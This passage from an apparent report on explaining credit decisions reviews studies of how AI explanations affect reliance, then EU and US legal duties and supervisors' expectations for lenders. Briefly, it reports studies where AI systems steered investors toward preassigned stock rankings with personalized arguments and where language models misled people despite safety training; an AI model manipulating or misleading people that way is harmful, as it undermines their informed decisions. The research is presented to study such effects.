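The argument is weaker for a model with thirty inputs. Somebody has to pick the two or three reasons that go in the letter, and could pick the ones least likely to provoke a complaint. The lender should set the selection rule in advance, for example by always giving the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, and give the full account to anyone who asks.

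### Explanations make people agree

The officer's explanation is harder to design than the applicant's because it should lead the officer to accept the model's recommendation when the recommendation is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In most experiments, explanations have been better at getting people to accept right recommendations than to overrule wrong ones.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies that credited explanations with better decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, people helped by the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%, so leaving the decision to the AI would have been most accurate. In such studies, anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked like an improvement.

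They therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. They recruited 1,626 people and compared several kinds of explanation with a display of the AI's answer and confidence. They also paid a bonus for accuracy, which participants could not earn on the reviews by copying the AI every time.

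On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding an explanation of the answer made no real difference, at 88%. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average. The logic questions followed the same pattern.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5 points better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the reviews were easy to spot, so participants learned to discount its advice.

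Explanations written by a current language model have produced a similar result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised all of them and also gave some of them written reasons. The researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. People who got reasons followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without reasons, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Overall accuracy was about 3 points higher with reasons.

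Half of the participants also saw GPT-5.1's separate assessments, one based on the photographs alone and one on the technical details alone. Participants ignored conflicts between the two, even though a conflict might be a warning. When the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more, although the researchers had arranged for it to be no more accurate in those cases. Seeing the separate assessments made participants 4.9 points more likely to follow correct advice and 6.1 points less likely to reject wrong advice.

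Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × 4.9) − (share that is wrong × 6.1)

At 75% this is a gain of about 2 points, which was too small for the experiment to confirm. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right only 40% of the time, as the loan model is for applicants with exactly one factor, they would lose about 2 points. The same display would help the officer on the easy applications and hurt on the hard ones. (None of the groups did especially well. They averaged between 62% and 67%, and would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice.)

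Afroogh and colleagues cite research suggesting that this pattern arises because people take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content.

### When over-reliance falls

Over-reliance, which means following an AI's wrong advice, isn't inevitable. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes the answer easy to check.

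They tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw a highlighted line marking the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, which people could solve without much help. On the largest mazes it reduced over-reliance. A second study replaced the highlighted line with written directions ("left, up, right"). The directions described the same route, but people had to trace it themselves, and they over-relied more than people who saw the line. In a third, exploratory study, the line turned blue after crossing a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

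Unlike most explanations of AI, the highlighted route lets people check the answer and prove it wrong. In the ISO/IEC draft's terms, it works as a justification. "Score 70, threshold 80" correctly gives the model's reason but doesn't help a loan officer find out whether the applicant will repay. A more useful line might be "We found no credit records in this country before last year," because the officer can then ask whether the applicant used to live abroad.

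Other evidence favours explanations that people can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of mind by 12%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists cognitive forcing among the methods that helped. One form makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. The review lists explanations based on features or similar examples, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, as having no effect. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so experienced loan officers might react differently.

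Simply warning people about a model's limits seems to achieve little. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to an AI that looks for skin cancer. One introduction warned them by showing that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the result. Participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions. The introductions accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how closely these ratings matched the AI's real performance, and the warning's effect was inconsistent.

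The set of 15 predictions each person saw accounted for about 31%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But much of it could be arithmetic, because if everyone gave ratings of around 70% whatever they saw, the ratings would still be close to the truth for some sets of predictions and far from it for others. Participants also never learned which predictions were correct, so they had little chance to improve.

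This suggests the officer's explanation may not work well, because it relies on the same kind of warning. The lender could strengthen it by having officers record their own view first and telling them which of their decisions turned out well.

### Explanations that language models write

Language models make it easy to tailor explanations. A lender could give a model the facts of a refusal and ask for a version suited to each applicant's age, education and mood. People tend to like the results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind that SHAP and LIME produce, with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01.

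The experiment didn't test whether people had understood the charts or whether the predictions deserved more trust. GPT-5.6 Sol also had instructions to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and its text about a factory's defect detector said that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from text that effectively promoted the charts.

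A company can't prevent over-reliance just by removing persuasive language from its explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. None of the explanations made people measurably more accurate. Reliance on the predictions rose most clearly with the neutral explanation, mostly in cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanation slowed people down and didn't clearly increase reliance, perhaps because they found it overdone.

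Subtler tailoring may be more powerful. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three similar stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the investor thought. For half of the investors, it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. Of these, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their rankings moved further towards the assigned one. Adapting the AI's manner of speaking to the investor's personality had no reliable effect.

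Investors who received personalized arguments noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced. But they didn't rate the AI as detectably more correct, intelligent or trustworthy, so a company that monitored only customer ratings would have missed the effect. The AI used the same evidence with everyone, so keeping the facts the same, though necessary when tailoring an explanation, doesn't stop the tailoring from steering people.

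The danger is greater when the content is false. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared language models with people paid to persuade others. Only some models beat the humans at leading people to correct answers. The models' advantage was more consistent when the aim was to mislead, and their safety training didn't stop them from misleading people.

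People have some resistance to poor arguments. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI that justified it badly. But this resistance doesn't protect them from good arguments for a wrong answer.

A lender that uses a language model to write rejection letters should limit the model to wording. Ordinary software can supply the reason, the change that would have led to approval and the contact details, then check that all three are still in the finished letter. The lender should adapt the letter to what applicants need in order to understand it, such as a particular language or reading level, and should not use what it knows about their values and worries.

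### Measuring whether trust is warranted

Researchers have often judged explanations by asking people how much they trust the system. But trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and either can be misplaced. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) defines warranted trust in the usual way, as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. Researchers test for it by changing the system's quality and checking whether people's reliance changes too. The lender could give some officers a deliberately worsened copy of its model, using old applications so that no applicant is harmed. If those officers accept the worsened model's advice as often as their colleagues accept the real model's, their trust doesn't depend on the model's quality.

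Another test has people decide, see the advice, and decide again. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that researchers calculate from the results:

relative AI reliance = times a person switched to the right answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times a person kept the right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

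Suppose officers review 100 old applications. They are wrong at first and the model is right in 30 cases, and the reverse is true in 20. In the other 50, they and the model agree. These invented results compare advice with and without an explanation:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the right answer | 15 of 30 (50%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Kept the right answer | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
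| Right decisions among the 50 disagreements | 27 | 29 |

The officers make two more correct decisions, which a vendor could truthfully advertise, but only because they follow the model's advice more often. If the model got worse, or the lender used it on harder cases, the explanation would cause more mistakes than it prevented. An explanation that helped officers tell good advice from bad would raise both percentages, or raise one without lowering the other.

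Explanations for applicants need a different test, because applicants aren't choosing whether to accept advice. The lender can show the letter to people who have never seen the model, ask what they would do to get the loan, and check their answers against the model's formula. The lender should also compare the number of review requests before and after any change to the letter. If a friendlier letter halves the number of requests while the model still refuses the same people, the lender has made its mistakes harder to find.

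## Giving the explanations that law and supervisors require

EU and US law give applicants a right to reasons when a lender refuses them, so that they can contest the decision and someone is accountable for it. The law sets this minimum because lenders would otherwise have a reason to send whichever explanation brings the fewest complaints. Bank and insurance supervisors are concerned with whether an institution understands its models well enough to control them, so a lender can satisfy its supervisor and still owe its applicants an explanation.

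### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may automate such decisions only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the applicant give their side, contest the result and have a person step in.

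The GDPR also entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The lender must provide this when it obtains the applicant's data and again if the applicant asks, normally within a month. But only the preamble mentions an explanation of the decision itself, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether applicants had a right to one. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that they do.

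The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this information was inadequate. The Vienna authority that had to enforce the judgment then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing more.

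A second court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to hand over the woman's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers so that the woman could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a way that let her understand which data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court added that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

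The word "actually" means that the explanation must be correct, as NIST's principles also require. A letter that gave the applicant's income as the reason for refusal, when the model's real reason was her short credit history, would break the law however clear it was. The agency also had to explain why the good score it had disclosed differed from the assessment behind the refusal. However, the Court did not require enough detail for the applicant to verify the explanation alone. She has a separate right to see and correct her data, but if she suspects the explanation is false, she will probably need an authority or a court to check it.

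Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court rejected that rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant gets to see. Trade secrecy should seldom stop a lender from explaining how it decides, because an explanation such as "We approve only applicants who have both a steady income and a long history" reveals neither the points in its scoring system nor the cut-off.

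The duty can fall on a company that only supplies a score. The Court had already ruled, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it (*How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox). No exact threshold exists for how much a loan officer has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, but an officer who confirms every refusal in ten seconds probably does too little.

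### The AI Act's two duties and their confusing dates

The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), part of the AI Act, closes some of this gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final choice. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it will mainly be used for decisions in which a person took part.

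At an earlier stage, Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions. A bank that buys a model will need this information to write its Article 86 explanations. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) complained in *Explainable AI Policy* that the 2021 draft of Article 13 gave no guidance on the level or type of explainability, and the final text doesn't specify a method either.

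As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply to lenders' systems, and it is unclear whether Article 86 does. Under the European Union's *Article 113* (2024), most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union amended the Act and postponed three sections to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include credit assessment, according to National Law Review. Article 13 is in one of those sections. The amendment does not postpone Article 86, so formally it has applied since August. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

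An applicant could therefore argue that the right already exists, and a lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The lender probably has the better argument. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a model in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their existing systems into line.

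The toy loan model probably falls outside the AI Act, because a person wrote its rules and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out such rules. A trained model that had learned the same points would fall under the Act, but the GDPR does not distinguish between the two.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower but more precise duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. The regulation's section on refusals, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the US consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), requires a lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice to a consumer must be in writing, unless the lender received no more than 150 applications in the previous year. The notice must either state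 the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. If it only tells the applicant how to get them, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer.

The lender must give the principal reasons for its decision. The regulation expressly rejects the common practice of stating only that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. "You scored 70 and needed 80" therefore breaks the rule, even though it is a faithful explanation of the decision.

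The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile". Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" is a sufficient reason to give an applicant who has only a steady income. A lender that buys a credit score can't simply pass on the factors that lowered that score, because it must give the reasons for its own refusal.

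The comment also accepts particular ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and report the factors that fall furthest below it. Half of the lender's 200 applicants have a steady income and half have a long history, so the averages are 10 points for income and 5 for history. The applicant with only a steady income is 10 points above average on income and 5 below on history, which makes history the reason. (The 20-point bonus belongs to neither factor alone, and the comment has no rule for dividing it. In this case the answer is the same however the lender does so.)

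On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars, from 2022 and 2023, about refusals by complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the later one, it had said that lenders could not rely on the reasons in its sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the regulator as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce the documents in the meantime. The text of the regulation has not changed. It still requires accurate reasons and has no exception for complex models, so a lender that became less careful about its reasons after the withdrawal would be taking a risk.

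The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* lists three major changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. However, one limits what applicants can do with the reasons they receive, because the regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate. If the lender approved group Y far less often than group X, a refused applicant from Y would still get an accurate reason, but would find it harder to use this law to challenge the pattern.

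### Which kind of explanation would be enough

Suppose the lender wants to send a single statement to the applicant who has a steady income but not a long credit history. It could send a list of Shapley values (+11 for income and −14 for history), the formula, or the sentence "With a long credit history, you would have got the loan." The table gives the most likely answer to whether each statement would satisfy each law, assuming the law covers the decision. Every "probably" marks a point without a clear ruling.

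| Statement | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Probably not alone: the numbers need an explanation | No: they omit the system's role | Probably not alone, but they may help choose the reasons |
| Formula | Not if it is complex; a short one might do with a plain account of it | No: it omits the system's role | Probably not: the applicant would have to work out the reason |
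| Counterfactual | Yes, if the national court finds it clear enough | Probably not alone: it gives a main element but omits the system's role | Probably, if it names every principal reason |

Shapley values are closer to the American rules than they look. For a model that only adds up points, the interventional version gives each factor

share of factor *i* = points for factor *i* − average points for factor *i*

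This is the comparison with all applicants that the CFPB accepts. With the lender's bonus, the results no longer match, and history gets −14 instead of −5. The comment allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but doesn't specify how similar they have to be when factors interact. The conditional version is worse because it can give a share to a postcode that the model never used, and a lender that listed the postcode in its notice would be reporting a factor it had not scored.

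Counterfactuals can also fall short of the American rules by leaving out a principal reason for a refusal. In a model with thirty inputs, a slightly higher income might be the smallest change that reverses the decision, even though a past bankruptcy lowered the applicant's score far more. A letter that mentioned only income would omit the bankruptcy. A list of principal reasons can be incomplete in another way. If an applicant falls short on both income and length of credit history, a lender could correctly list both in a US notice without explaining that improving only one of them won't help.

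The lender can avoid most of these questions by combining a few sentences:

"Our computer system made this decision using two facts about you, your steady income and your short credit history. We approve only people who have both a steady income and a long credit history, so we refused your loan because your history is short. You would have got the loan with a long history. If either fact is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of our lending team to review it."

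This is 82 words long. In the US, the lender would have to add its address, the standard notice about discrimination and the name of the federal agency that oversees it.

### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors approach explanation through model risk, which is the danger that a bank loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, reviewed six guidelines from five countries for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports supervisors around the world. (The views are the writers' own.) Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability. In the others it is implicit, because a bank can't meet ordinary requirements without it:

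- Directors have to understand a model well enough to challenge it.
- Documents have to set out its theory, assumptions and limits.
- Validators who did not build it have to judge whether its design is sound.
- Staff who use it have to be able to question its assumptions when a result looks odd.

A bank could do all of this for the loan model in an afternoon. For a neural network with billions of parameters, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that strict compliance is possible. They warn supervisors that the available techniques can be inaccurate or misleading, can give very different explanations after small changes to the input, and may not hold for a wider population. There is also no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct. The guidelines require the most scrutiny for the riskiest models, and a model is riskier if it is hard to explain.

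Models bought from vendors are even harder to explain, since a vendor may refuse to reveal how its model works. In a UK survey that the paper cites, about half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. Japan's guideline allows a bank to validate such a model with the best information it can get, while the United Arab Emirates' guideline treats a model as unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it.

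The American part of the review is already out of date. On 17 April 2026 US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance and, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), also rescinded the handbook booklet that dealt with AI explainability. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the new guidance covers conventional AI models but not generative AI or AI agents. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) notes that one regulator said non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so banks can ignore the guidance more safely than a rule.

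### Allowing less explainable models, with safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would first make developers justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in varied conditions. Where the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better", supervisors might then allow it even though it falls somewhat short of their standard for explainability. The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the use is. In return the bank would accept safeguards, which could include:

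- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stricter control of data, and human oversight
- circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it proves faulty

They suggest extra limits on black-box models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow these models only for certain kinds of loan or set a higher output floor. Under the international Basel III rules, the output floor stops a bank's own models from reducing its total measured risk below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard figure were £100 million, the floor would be £72.5 million, and a supervisor might raise it to, say, £85 million for a bank that used a black-box model.

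None of these safeguards explains anything. The loan model would pass them easily, without tripping a circuit breaker, because it gives the same answer every time, its approval rate is steady and 90% of its borrowers repay. It would still turn away 24 of the 40 people with exactly one factor who would have repaid, and nobody would have to tell them why. Human oversight is the only safeguard on the list that might help them, but an officer who can't see the model's reasons has little basis for oversight. Witzel and colleagues want policy makers to distinguish explanations built into a model from ones added afterwards, especially for high-risk uses. They work for a company that develops explainable models, so they stand to benefit from that distinction, but Rudin reached a similar view without such an interest.

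The proposal is more reasonable for flagging suspicious payments than for refusing loans. When staff investigate the payments a model flags, stability tests and monitoring may protect the bank better than a chart of doubtful attributions. The case for applying it to loan refusals is weak because the proposal requires a large gain in performance, and interpretable models often perform almost as well as black boxes on tabular data. A supervisor's permission also would not change the bank's duties to applicants, because the Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note that the existing guidelines contain little about customers, and they think that should change.

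### Insurance

The international association of insurance supervisors gave more specific advice on AI in a July 2025 paper, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. Supervisors should require insurers to give meaningful explanations of their AI systems' outcomes, especially those that affect customers or the insurer's solvency. Someone within the insurer must be clearly accountable for this. The association singles out decisions on claims and disputes about them.

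It offers insurers several ways to comply. They could use only simple models, or use complex ones just to challenge and refine traditional calculations. They could use complex models with Shapley values or LIME, if they recognise the limits of those tools. Where the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, they should consider a simpler model. If that isn't possible, they should document other controls, and a system that meets unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

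Such an explanation can easily go wrong. In one of the association's examples, an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer can't tell whether driving history raised or lowered the premium. Turning Shapley values into percentages like these removes their signs. The refused loan applicant's +11 and −14 would become "steady income, 44% impact; credit history, 56% impact", and the applicant would reasonably conclude that a steady income had counted against them.

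### How required explanations fail

The most common failure is giving a generic reason. "You did not meet our lending criteria" is true of everyone the lender refuses, so it can't help anybody find a mistake. A simple check is to count the different reasons in the lender's letters. Applicants refused by the loan model fall into three kinds, and the letters should differ between them.

A second failure is to choose the reason from a list of acceptable ones after the decision has been made. In the Austrian case, the company gave the woman an explanation that did not match the assessment behind her refusal. The lender can prevent this by having the software that makes each decision also record the reason and the model version at that moment. An auditor can later run the application through that version again and compare the results.

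A specific and correct reason is of little use to an applicant who has no way to get the decision reconsidered. The American notice names the lender and a federal agency, but the notice rules don't oblige the lender to reconsider. EU law provides for human intervention when a decision is fully automated, but the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and some information that the model lacked. A reviewer who sees only "score 70, cut-off 80" will refuse the applicant again. The lender can check whether its reviews work by counting how many of them reverse a decision. Of the 20 people it refuses who have only a steady income, 12 would have repaid, so if all 20 asked for a review and were refused again, the right of appeal would have no practical effect.
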